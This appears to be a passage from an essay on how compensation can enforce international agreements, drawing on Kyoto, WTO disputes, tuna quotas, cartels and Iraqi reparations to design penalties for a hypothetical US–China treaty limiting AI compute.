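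Whether Penance-m escapes Barrett's limit depends on how much weight the bystanders' losses deserve. In the example, the four innocent countries get 36 in total if one of them punishes and 44 if none does. The three bystanders could pay the punisher slightly more than 1 to forgive, and everyone would be better off. The agreement passes the weak test only because that test excludes such payments, which seem quite likely among allied governments. A government could also repay the favour through trade or defence instead of money.

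In Barrett's model, each country either makes its full cut or does nothing. Under that assumption, negotiators seemed to face a choice between a deep treaty with few members and a shallow one with many. Asheim and Holtsmark (2009), in *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation*, let each country choose any level of emissions. They prove that if the discount factor is high enough, an efficient agreement among all countries can always pass the weak test, so negotiators don't have to make that choice.

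Even when countries can make partial cuts, the victims cannot always share the punishment equally. If the four innocent countries each dropped a quarter of their cuts, each would save 1 but lose 3 in benefits, because every country suffers when total cuts fall. They would still prefer to forgive.

### Linear compensation

Total cuts need not fall during the punishment if the violator does more than its normal share. In the five-country example, if the violator makes one and a third times its usual cut and the other four each cut a twelfth less, total cuts and benefits stay the same. The extra cuts cost the violator 1.33, or 1.2 after discounting at δ = 0.9, which exceeds its gain of 1 from the breach. Each of the others saves 0.33, so none has a reason to forgive the violator, and the punishment harms no other country.

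Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, developed this idea into a rule they call linear compensation. Each country starts with a target. If it contributes less than it owes, the difference is its shortfall, and its duty for the next period is

target + (own shortfall − average shortfall) × factor.

Suppose each of five countries has to cut 10 units, one cuts only 5, and the factor is 1.2. The average shortfall is 1. In the next period the violator has to cut 14.8 and each of the others 8.8, so the total is still 50. If all five do so, each has to cut 10 again in the following period.

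If the violator cuts only 5 again, its shortfall is 9.8 and its next duty rises to 19.4, while the others' duties fall to about 7.6. The penalty grows each time the violator refuses, without anyone threatening to end the agreement permanently. Small mistakes lead to small adjustments, and one mistake doesn't start a cycle of retaliation, because the rule compares each contribution with the country's current duty instead of its original target. Heitzig and colleagues liken this to the standing that players gain and lose in contrite tit for tat.

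The paper proves that the rule is strongly renegotiation-proof. No other plan can raise the total payoff, so any change that helps one country must hurt another. It also shows that no group of countries can gain by falling short together, a result that was not needed for the two-party theorem. If all countries benefit equally from the cuts, a factor slightly above 1/δ is large enough.

The proof assumes that everyone can see what each country contributed, that the members know the best total and have already agreed how to divide it, and that an extra cut costs the same everywhere. An international market in emission permits would equalize that cost, because a country with high costs could buy cuts from one with lower costs. The proof also puts no limit on how large a country's duty can become, or on how far the others can relax theirs. Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge that with such limits,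 the rule may fail to deter a long series of large shortfalls unless countries care enough about the future.

### The Kyoto penalty

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had a simpler payback rule. It required about 37 industrialised countries to cut their emissions in 2008–2012 to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels. Under procedures that negotiators settled at Marrakesh in 2001 and the members adopted in 2005, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%, so a country 100 million tonnes over would have had its next quota cut by 130 million. A country over its limit also had to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and it lost the right to sell emission permits in the meantime.

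This closely resembles penance. The violator bears the burden, the other members benefit from its extra cuts, and none of them has to suspend its own cuts. Afterwards, all members return to their normal limits. The injured countries therefore have little reason to waive the penalty, and in that respect the Kyoto rule is better than Getting Even.

Heitzig and colleagues still see a flaw in Kyoto's rule. The violator's extra cuts would push total cuts above the efficient level, giving members a reason to renegotiate and lower everyone's duties. Under linear compensation, the others would cut less while the violator cut more, so nobody could propose a more efficient total. The researchers suggest that Kyoto's rule might have worked better with this change and a different factor.

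The 30% was also small for such a long delay. If a tonne costs the same to cut in either period, the penalty for postponing cuts by five years is equivalent to interest of about 5.4% a year. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 per year values 1.3 tonnes of cuts five years later the same as 0.77 of a tonne today, so it would gain by waiting even if it intended to make all the extra cuts. At that rate of discounting, the formula of Heitzig and colleagues gives a penalty factor of up to 1.7.

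The main problem was that a country could avoid the penalty, and a larger factor would not have prevented this. The penalty came out of the country's quota for the next period, but when the members adopted the rule they had not negotiated any quotas beyond 2012. A country that expected a penalty could hold out for a looser quota to offset it, or refuse to accept a quota. The members agreed on limits for 2013–2020 only in December 2012, and the amendment containing them took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period. Japan and Russia had already announced that they would not take on new limits unless all the major emitters did.

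Kyoto also relied on the violator to carry out its own punishment. Harstad's lecture slides *Repeated Games and SPE* (2019) list the absence of third-party enforcement among the protocol's basic features. A committee called the Enforcement Branch could declare a country in breach and reduce its quota, but it could not make the country emit less. A country that missed its reduced quota would have to make further cuts, and as Heitzig and colleagues point out, one that never made them would go unpunished. The committee could stop a country from selling permits, but a country far over its limit would have had few to sell. The penalty's legal force was also in doubt, because the protocol required an amendment for binding consequences and the members never adopted one.

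A country could also leave the protocol with a year's notice, and Canada gave notice in December 2011. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying in would mean transferring $14 billion from Canadian taxpayers to other countries, or $1,600 per family (Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre 2013, *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?*). The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, before the Enforcement Branch could judge whether Canada had met its target or impose the penalty. Members first had to complete the period and then had another 100 days to put their accounts in order.

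*The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* reports that Canada, the United States and the European Union all supported a strong compliance system during the Kyoto negotiations, apparently assuming that some other country would be penalised under it. The United States never ratified the protocol.

No country appears to have made the extra 30% cut, so nobody knows whether a member that stayed would have accepted it. Some members were in little danger of exceeding their limits, and Hovi and colleagues describe the targets of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus as lenient. They argue that an effective climate agreement needs incentives to join, to stay and to comply, and they doubt that governments would agree to all three. Kyoto had a penalty for failing to comply, but none for leaving or staying out. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals restricted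 trade between members and non-members. Barrett considers this difference important, but adds that rich countries had good reason to ban those chemicals whatever others did.

### Two leading states and their allies

An agreement dominated by two states avoids much of Barrett's problem, because one state can punish the other without harming bystanders. Agreements that include everyone are harder to sustain. *Renegotiations in the Greenhouse* (Weikard, Dellink and van Ierland, 2010) found that a coalition of all the parties in its numerical climate model was unstable, although, according to Heitzig and colleagues, the option to retaliate improved the prospects for cooperation.

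The problem would return if the United States had an ally that could run its own frontier program. Suppose Gan's game is extended to include this ally, and the three states expect equal shares of strategic control if all hold back. Restraint is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 4/3) − 0.2 = 1.9 to each. After a Chinese breach, the treaty could release the United States and its ally from the limit while China stayed within it. If the two ran separate programs, and the risk of catastrophe rose to 40% as in any race between two states, each would get 1.0. Since this is less than the 1.9 from restraint, both would rather forgive the breach.

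If the treaty released only the United States, that country would get 3.2 and have no reason to forgive. Its ally would get 0.6, a loss of 1.3, exactly what the United States gains. The United States could therefore compensate its ally only by giving up its whole gain. If it did not, the ally would have good reason to press it to forgive. The two could also pool their work in a single program, but together they would be no better off than under the agreement.

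Moving quota from the violator to the victims avoids this conflict. Total computing power stays the same, every victim receives a share, and no ally falls far behind another state. This is essentially linear compensation, with the duty to hold back measured in compute. Linear compensation also resists joint shortfalls, which would be valuable because a leading state might otherwise shift forbidden work to an ally's data centres and share the results.

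The factor would have to be larger for AI than for climate. In the earlier breach of 50,000 chip-years, the average shortfall between two states is half the violator's, or 25,000. With δ = 0.9 and the climate factor of 1.11, the violator would transfer about 27,800 chip-years of quota to the victim. That factor is enough for emissions because a country that pollutes also damages its own climate. A government that sees no danger to itself in its own AI program lacks this reason to comply. For such a government, the formula gives a factor of 2.22 and a transfer of about 55,600 chip-years, before any allowance for breaches that monitors miss.

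The escalation that makes linear compensation hard to refuse is also limited, because a state can't lose more than its whole quota. More importantly, a country can largely make up for an extra tonne of carbon dioxide by emitting a tonne less a few years later, but a state that has gained a decisive lead in AI can't undo it by holding back afterwards. Climate negotiators can also work from public estimates of each country's emissions, while an AI violator would hide its training runs.

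Leaving an AI agreement would also have different consequences from leaving Kyoto. Canada kept benefiting from the other members' cuts after it left, because nobody can withhold the benefits of a stable climate from one country. If the United States or China left an AI agreement, the other would probably drop its own limit, so neither could expect to benefit from the other's restraint for long. A smaller ally would be closer to Canada's position, because the United States and China might well keep to the limit without it. But they could deter it from leaving by refusing to supply advanced chips to countries outside the agreement, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members.

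The leading states could still avoid Kyoto's design mistakes. Quotas should continue automatically until the parties agree on new ones, so that there is always a next period's quota to subtract a penalty from. The penalty should grow with the time between breach and payment. Someone other than the violator should be able to enforce it, for example by withholding chip licences or pledged chips. The notice period for withdrawal should be longer than an investigation takes, and debts from earlier breaches should survive withdrawal. The MIRI draft goes further by requiring a departing state to give up its large chip clusters, though someone would have to make that state comply.

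The order in which countries join may matter too. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement* argues that any government in the negotiations can block a compliance system, so a group of willing countries should adopt the rules first and admit reluctant ones later. For AI, that first group would have to include both the United States and China. Their allies could then join under the existing rules, but they would want to know beforehand which of them would receive quota if the other side committed a breach, and which would have to compensate the other side if the country leading their own side cheated.

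## Compensation in trade, fisheries, cartels and war reparations

No country appears to have served the Kyoto penalty, but in other fields states and firms have compensated one another for breaking agreements. In each case it matters who paid, what made them pay, whether the breach ended and whether cooperation resumed. Whether the violator paid depended largely on what it expected to happen if it refused, because a legal duty to pay does little by itself to make a violator pay.

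### The legal duty to make amends

The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) require a state that breaks an international obligation to make full reparation for the injury, material or moral. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of existing law. They allow three forms of reparation, alone or combined. Restitution restores the situation that existed before the breach, compensation pays for the damage, and satisfaction is typically an apology or an admission. After a breach of an AI limit, the violator might shut down the illicit data centre, transfer chips or quota, and admit the breach.

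Full reparation is based on the victim's loss, which may be less than the payment needed to deter a breach. With Gan's payoffs, a payment of 2.11 fully compensates the victim, but deterrence requires 2.9 at the alarm rates assumed earlier. An AI treaty should therefore set its own, higher payment. It could do so because a treaty's "tailor-made" remedies usually prevail over the general rules, as the textbook chapter *State responsibility* explains.

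The duty to compensate is harder to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a claim only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The Security Council is responsible for enforcing the court's judgments, and the United States and China can each veto enforcement. The injured state may also suspend some of its own obligations to the violator, which lawyers call a countermeasure. If the agreement limits AI, the obvious countermeasure is to stop observing the limit, but that would start the race the victim wants to avoid.

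### Compensation and retaliation in trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has gone furthest in closing this gap. A panel decides whether a country has broken its trade commitments, and the members adopt the panel's report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. The loser therefore can't veto a finding against itself, although it could in the two-member council of the MIRI draft. It then gets a reasonable time to comply, normally no more than 15 months.

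If the loser misses that deadline, the two sides negotiate compensation. If they fail to agree within 20 days, the winner may ask the members for permission to retaliate by suspending some of its own commitments, which usually means raising tariffs. The members must grant permission unless they all oppose it. If the loser disputes the amount of retaliation, an arbitrator settles it.

Under WTO rules, compensation is voluntary, and both compensation and retaliation are temporary substitutes for ending the breach. Retaliation must be "equivalent" to the harm. *Why compensation cannot replace trade retaliation* (2009) argues that the rules leave it unclear whether retaliation is meant to restore the balance, force the violator to comply or punish it. A penalty equal to the harm suits the first aim. It is a weak deterrent because it starts only after the deadline for compliance, so the violator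 keeps whatever it gained during the litigation.

The procedure is also slow compared with the pace of AI development. Even on the official timetable, a case with an appeal takes about a year, compliance can take up to 15 months more, and arbitration takes another two months. In Gan's main example, a pause can hold for only 18.9 months, even if the victim can respond to a breach immediately.

Since December 2019, the loser of a WTO dispute has also been able to block a ruling by appealing it, because an appeal suspends the panel's report and the WTO's Appellate Body has too few members to hear the case. Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that the United States blocked new appointments for the 95th time in February 2026, while appealing a ruling to that same body. An AI treaty with a neutral tribunal would face the same danger if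 either superpower could leave the tribunal's seats empty.

### American payments to Brazil over cotton

In 2002 Brazil complained that American subsidies to cotton growers were depressing world prices. WTO panels ruled against the United States in 2004, and again in 2007 after it had made some changes that Brazil considered inadequate. The US Congressional Research Service reports that Brazil then announced retaliation against up to $829.3 million of American trade for the year beginning in April 2010.

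Brazil faced the forgiveness temptation because higher tariffs on American goods would have raised costs for its manufacturers and prices for its consumers. It argued that the tariffs would hurt Brazil more than American exporters, and asked to suspend American patents, copyrights and other rights instead. The arbitrators allowed this for retaliation above a certain threshold, and these suspensions made up $268.3 million of the announced total. This part of the threat resembled a one-sided advance, because it would have released Brazil from an obligation in a way that hurt the United States and could benefit Brazil, since a country can gain by ignoring foreign patents.

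The United States agreed to pay before Brazil began to retaliate. From 2010 it sent $12.275 million a month, or $147.3 million a year, to a fund for Brazil's cotton sector, and Brazil held off until Congress could rewrite the subsidies in its next farm law. The annual payment was less than a fifth of the trade Brazil had threatened to target.

Some members of the US House of Representatives tried to ban the payments in 2011 and failed. In September 2013 the Department of Agriculture cut the monthly payment to $4.9 million, citing automatic budget cuts, and in October it stopped paying. Agriculture Secretary Tom Vilsack said the government no longer had the authority to continue. Brazil renewed its threat to retaliate, as Agri-Pulse reported.

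A year later the two governments settled. *United States and Brazil Reach Agreement to End WTO Cotton Dispute* (2014), from the Office of the US Trade Representative, gives the main terms. The United States would make a final payment of $300 million and tighten its guarantees for loans to foreign buyers of American farm products. Brazil would drop the case, give up its right to retaliate and bring no new case against American cotton support while the 2014 farm law was in force. The final payment brought the total to $805.5 million, according to The Hagstrom Report's *Total cotton payments over $800 million*.

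This sequence resembles Goldlücke and Kranz's scheme, in which a violator that misses a payment faces a penalty. Brazil never had to carry out the penalty, and the final payment equalled about two years of instalments. But the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP) called the $300 million "relatively paltry" for a country giving up its right to challenge the new subsidies.

The breach ended only in part and for a few years. The 2014 farm law excluded cotton from the main price and income support programs that covered other crops and left it mostly with subsidised insurance. Cotton prices then fell, and growers lobbied for cotton to be included again. In February 2018, almost eight months before Brazil's promise expired, Congress made seed cotton (the harvested boll before processing) eligible for the main programs. The Congressional Research Service's *Seed Cotton as a Farm Program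 Crop* (2018) warned that this might revive the dispute. Support has since become more generous. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) says that by autumn 2026 the price below which growers can receive payments will have risen by 14%.

Brazil and the United States kept trading and Brazil did not retaliate, so cooperation never broke down. Their other quarrels remain unsettled, and in July 2026 Brazil opened a separate WTO dispute over additional American duties on its products (Raja, 2026, *Brazil initiates dispute over additional duties imposed by US*).

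Four West African cotton producers, Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali, had also asked for compensation. They never received it, according to an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2010), although Brazil's fund could pay for projects in sub-Saharan Africa and other developing regions. The United States compensated Brazil, which was able to threaten it. Smaller members of an AI agreement could also go uncompensated if each victim had to collect its own compensation.

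### The European music payment

The other American payment was much smaller. A 1998 law let many American shops and restaurants play radio and television music without paying royalties. The European Union complained, and in 2000 a WTO panel found that one of the law's two exemptions broke WTO rules. In November 2001, arbitrators valued the European loss at $1.1 million a year, according to USTR's *Section 110(5) of US Copyright Act*.

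In 2002 the European Union asked for permission to retaliate, but the two sides suspended the proceedings to negotiate. In June 2003 the United States agreed to pay a lump sum of $3.3 million for the three years ending in December 2004. The money went into a fund set up by European performing rights societies to help their members and promote authors' rights, according to Global Trade Magazine's *The wee organization that took on the U.S. copyright system*. The US government could pay partly because the Trade Act of 2002 had created a fund for WTO settlements (IPWatchdog, 2016). An AI treaty could likewise require each state to authorise its payments in advance, so that they would be harder for a budget dispute or a hostile legislature to stop than the cotton payments were.

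The exemption is still in place. In *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the European delegate responds to the latest US status report by again asking the United States to resolve the case as soon as possible. USTR's account mentions no payment after the lump sum. At the arbitrators' rate, the United States would owe about $24 million for the years since 2004, before interest.

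The United States has faced few consequences for refusing to pay. A trade quarrel over $1.1 million a year would hardly be worth the European Union's effort, so its threat to retaliate is not very credible. The same could happen with minor breaches of an AI limit if the victim had to start a new confrontation over each one. A treaty could avoid this by adding small debts together, or by deducting them automatically from the violator's next quota.

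### When compensation becomes a price

*Sec. 1111*, by the American budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, criticises the cotton payments on the grounds that taxpayers spent more than $700 million subsidising Brazilian growers so that American growers could keep subsidies that broke WTO rules. On this view, the United States bought permission to continue the breach. That description fits the music payment even better, because the payment covered a fixed period and the exemption continued after that period ended.

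An AI agreement could end up in the same arrangement. Suppose the violator advances in every round and pays the victim 0.6 each time, while the victim keeps to the limit. With Gan's payoffs, the violator gets 2.6 a round, slightly more than the 2.5 it would get by complying. The victim gets 1.2, which is less than half of what it would get if both sides complied but more than the 1.0 it would get in a race. Neither side then gains by returning to a race, and development continues with a 20% chance of catastrophe instead of 10%.

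A payment that rises with each breach removes the violator's reason to continue. If the violator owes 0.6 for its first breach and twice as much for the next, the second breach gains it 0.7 but makes it owe 1.2 a round later, or 1.08 after discounting. It would therefore breach once and then stop. Linear compensation has a similar effect, because a country's duty grows as long as it keeps falling short. The cotton payments, by contrast, were fixed. The United States owed $12.275 million a month however much it spent on cotton subsidies, so it gained nothing by cutting them sooner. It changed its policy mainly because Brazil could still retaliate.

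Rising payments still allow early breaches. This is tolerable for subsidies, which a government can end at any time, but a year of forbidden AI development may give the violator a permanent lead. The first payment should therefore exceed the gain from a breach, and the violator should have to shut down the project as well as pay. A rule requiring shutdown isn't enough by itself. WTO rules also prefer full compliance to compensation, yet the American music exemption has survived for 26 years after the ruling. Larger payments also make default more attractive, so the treaty needs a stronger penalty in reserve or a pledge that the violator cannot withdraw.

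### Fines and tariffs compared

Economists have asked whether the WTO should replace retaliation with fines. Limão and Saggi (2008) compare the two formally in *Tariff retaliation versus financial compensation in the enforcement of international trade agreements*. They find that after a breach, a fine compensates the victim more efficiently than retaliatory tariffs do. But if only the threat of tariffs can make the violator pay the fine, fines produce no more cooperation than tariffs alone.

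Suppose that retaliatory tariffs would cost the violator 100 and the victim 30. A fine of 80 would leave both better off than retaliation, because the violator would save 20 and the victim would receive 80 instead of losing 30. But the violator would not pay more than 100 to avoid losing 100, so the largest fine the victim can collect deters no more than the tariffs would.

The ceiling of 15 on payments in the AI game follows from the same reasoning. Fines can still make enforcement more likely, because they reduce the victim's temptation to forgive.

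In an earlier version of the paper, Saggi and Limão (2006) consider bonds that countries post with a third party. Such bonds need no tariffs to back them, and they can help countries too small to threaten retaliation. This supports placing chips in escrow with an independent host, provided the host is willing to act. It also suggests a way to protect the smaller members of an AI agreement, which would otherwise depend on the United States or China to collect compensation for them.

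### Repaying overfished tuna

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) makes its members repay overfishing in kind. It sets annual catch limits for several species and divides many of them among countries. Under a 1996 rule, a country that exceeded its limit for bluefin tuna or North Atlantic swordfish had to subtract the excess from its next limit. If it exceeded its limit in two consecutive periods, the commission could raise the deduction to at least 125% of the excess and recommend that other members stop importing the fish. ICCAT later extended the basic deduction to other species with catch limits.

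As with Kyoto's penalty, the other members have no reason to waive the deduction, because the fish the violator leaves in the sea add to the shared stock. Unlike Kyoto, ICCAT also regularly has a next period from which to subtract the debt.

However, the basic rate is too low to deter anyone. A fishing nation with a discount factor of 0.9 values a tonne given back a year later at only 0.9 tonnes today, so it still gains by overfishing. At the 125% rate, it loses the equivalent of 1.125 tonnes for each excess tonne if it gives the fish back after one year, but only 1.01 tonnes if it does so after two. Neither figure accounts for catches that inspectors miss.

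The largest test came in 2007, when the European Union exceeded its limit for eastern bluefin tuna by more than 4,000 tonnes. ICCAT let it spread the repayment over several years, and the EU accepted lower limits and remained a member. It had strong reasons to cooperate, because its fleets depended on ICCAT for their share of a valuable fishery and sold much of their catch to Japan, another member. Import bans were also a real possibility, since ICCAT had recommended one in 1999 against Equatorial Guinea, a member that had been catching bluefin without a quota.

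The later record is mixed. Eastern bluefin recovered, and ICCAT raised the total limit from 12,900 tonnes in 2011 to 40,570 tonnes in 2023. Repayment probably explains only part of the recovery, since ICCAT also cut quotas sharply, shortened fishing seasons and tightened inspection. For yellowfin tuna, ICCAT set a total limit of 110,000 tonnes without dividing it among all the members, and catches have repeatedly exceeded it. Without national quotas, it is hard to determine which country should repay the excess. A global cap on AI compute would have the same problem unless it gave each state a share.

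Repayment also covers only the catches that officials know about. In 2018 European police uncovered an illegal bluefin trade that Europol estimated at about 2,500 tonnes a year. Deductions work for tuna that boats land and report, much as a quota transfer would for a declared data centre.

### How cartels bought back their excess sales

Cartels are a closer parallel in one respect, because no court will enforce an illegal agreement. In the early 1990s, the main producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, secretly fixed prices and sales quotas, as did the producers of citric acid. Both cartels included the American company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM). Members reported their sales, and a firm that had sold more than its share was supposed to buy the excess from one that had sold less.

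Suppose a tonne costs 6 to produce and sells for 10, and one firm sells 6 tonnes above its quota while another sells 6 below. The first firm earns an extra 24. It then has to buy 6 tonnes from the second for 60, which saves it 36 in production costs, so it loses 24 on the purchase and its gain is cancelled. The second firm recovers the profit it lost. If the first firm won its extra sales by undercutting the cartel price, it ends up worse off than if it had complied, because it earned less on every tonne it sold at the lower price.

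The arrangement did not require proof of guilt. A firm that exceeded its quota had to make the same purchase whether it had cut prices or its customers had happened to order more. Without this rule, the other members might have treated a lucky year as cheating and started a price war. An AI treaty could handle small overruns the same way, by having any state that exceeded its compute quota transfer an amount equal to the excess to the other side, without an inquiry into its motives.

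The weakness is that a firm can save money by underreporting its sales. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, explain how such a cartel could work even though no firm could directly verify the others' prices or sales. In their model, a firm that reports higher sales pays more to the others, but the cartel is more likely to collapse into competition when total reported sales are lower. A firm that underreports therefore pays less now but puts its future profits at greater risk. With the right payments and risk of collapse, each firm charges the agreed price and reports honestly.

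In this model, a weak market can end the cartel even when every firm reports truthfully, because the reported total is then low. Collapse would hurt every member, so the firms would be tempted to forgive a low total and carry on. The payments between firms are a form of penance, but the threat of collapse that keeps their reports truthful is closer to mutual racing.

Two states that reported their own compute would need a severe threat of this kind. With Gan's payoffs, each state loses 15 in a permanent race, so a lie that saves a payment of 2.9 would have to raise the chance of that race by about 19 percentage points before it stopped being worthwhile. An agreement that relied so heavily on unverified reports would be very fragile. Counting chips at the factory would reduce the need for such threats, because the two governments' reports would have to add up to a total that inspectors already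 knew.

The firms paid to avoid a price war, which ADM could credibly threaten. It had built a very large lysine plant and warned its rivals that it could flood the market. For a while, the compensation rule helped to keep quotas intact. But an ADM executive had been an FBI informant since November 1992, before the lysine producers agreed on their quotas, and he secretly recorded their meetings. The FBI raided the company in 1995. ADM pleaded guilty the following year and paid a $100 million fine. The meetings and sales reports that held the cartels together also gave prosecutors evidence, a risk that a lawful treaty wouldn't face.

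### Iraq's payments for the invasion of Kuwait

Iraq paid the largest sum in any of these cases, and it had little choice. After a military coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council held Iraq liable for the damage and created the United Nations Compensation Commission to assess claims. The commission received about 2.7 million claims for a total of $352.5 billion and awarded $52.4 billion to individuals, companies, governments and international organisations.

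A share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for the awards. The Security Council first set the share at up to 30%, but substantial payments could not start until Iraq began selling oil under UN supervision in December 1996. The Council reduced the share to 25% in 2000 and 5% in 2003. Iraq stopped paying in 2014, while it was fighting the Islamic State, resumed in 2018 and made the last payment in January 2022.

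Iraq's payments compensated victims on a scale that no voluntary scheme has matched, but they were not penance in the sense used here. War had already ended the breach, and Iraq paid because the Security Council controlled its access to the oil market, not to return to an agreement it valued. Libya, by contrast, negotiated its Lockerbie payments and knew which sanctions each instalment would lift.

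The burden also fell largely on people who had not ordered the invasion. Iraq paid most of the $52.4 billion after the fall of Saddam Hussein, and it restored normal relations with Kuwait only then. A dictator who expects his successors to pay has little reason to be deterred. An AI treaty would have a milder version of this problem if a government could breach it near the end of its term and leave the penance to its successor. This is another reason to collect compensation quickly or hold a deposit.

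Nobody could impose such a settlement on the United States or China without defeating it in a war. Both have nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council, so compensation between them works only if the violator prefers it to the alternative.

### Where AI limits would fall

The table compares the cases by the conditions that seem to have made payment possible. It separates AI breaches into small overruns and decisive leads, because the two have little in common.

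| Case | Size of the stakes | Could the breach be reversed? | Outside enforcement | Repeated dealings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Yes, by cutting subsidies | WTO authorised retaliation, but Brazil had to carry it out | Yes, through trade |
| Music royalties | About $1 million a year | Yes, by changing the law | Same, but the EU had little reason to act | Yes, through trade |
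| Atlantic tuna | Part of a country's catch | Largely, unless the stock collapses | Import bans by other members | Yes, through yearly quotas |
| Lysine and citric acid | A small part of yearly sales | Yes, by buying back the excess | None | Yes, through regular sales reports |
| Iraq | $52.4 billion | Occupation yes, many losses no | UN control of oil revenue | Little that Iraq valued |
| AI: small breach found early | Moderate | Mostly, if the violator stops | None, unless the states pledge assets | Yes, while the agreement lasts |
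| AI: decisive lead | Possibly control over the future | Probably not | None that could overpower the violator | May end with the breach |

A small AI breach most resembles the tuna and cartel cases. The two states would deal with each other repeatedly, the violator could return what it had taken, and an automatic deduction or transfer would avoid an argument about blame. Secrecy would be a greater obstacle than in the trade disputes, where the subsidies and the music exemption were written into published laws.

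In none of the voluntary cases did the violator gain anything like a decisive lead in AI. Brazil and the European Union could wait years for a settlement because the United States could not permanently escape their claims by subsidizing cotton or letting restaurants play music for free. Iraq's invasion did threaten Kuwait's survival, and compensation began only after an army had driven Iraq out.
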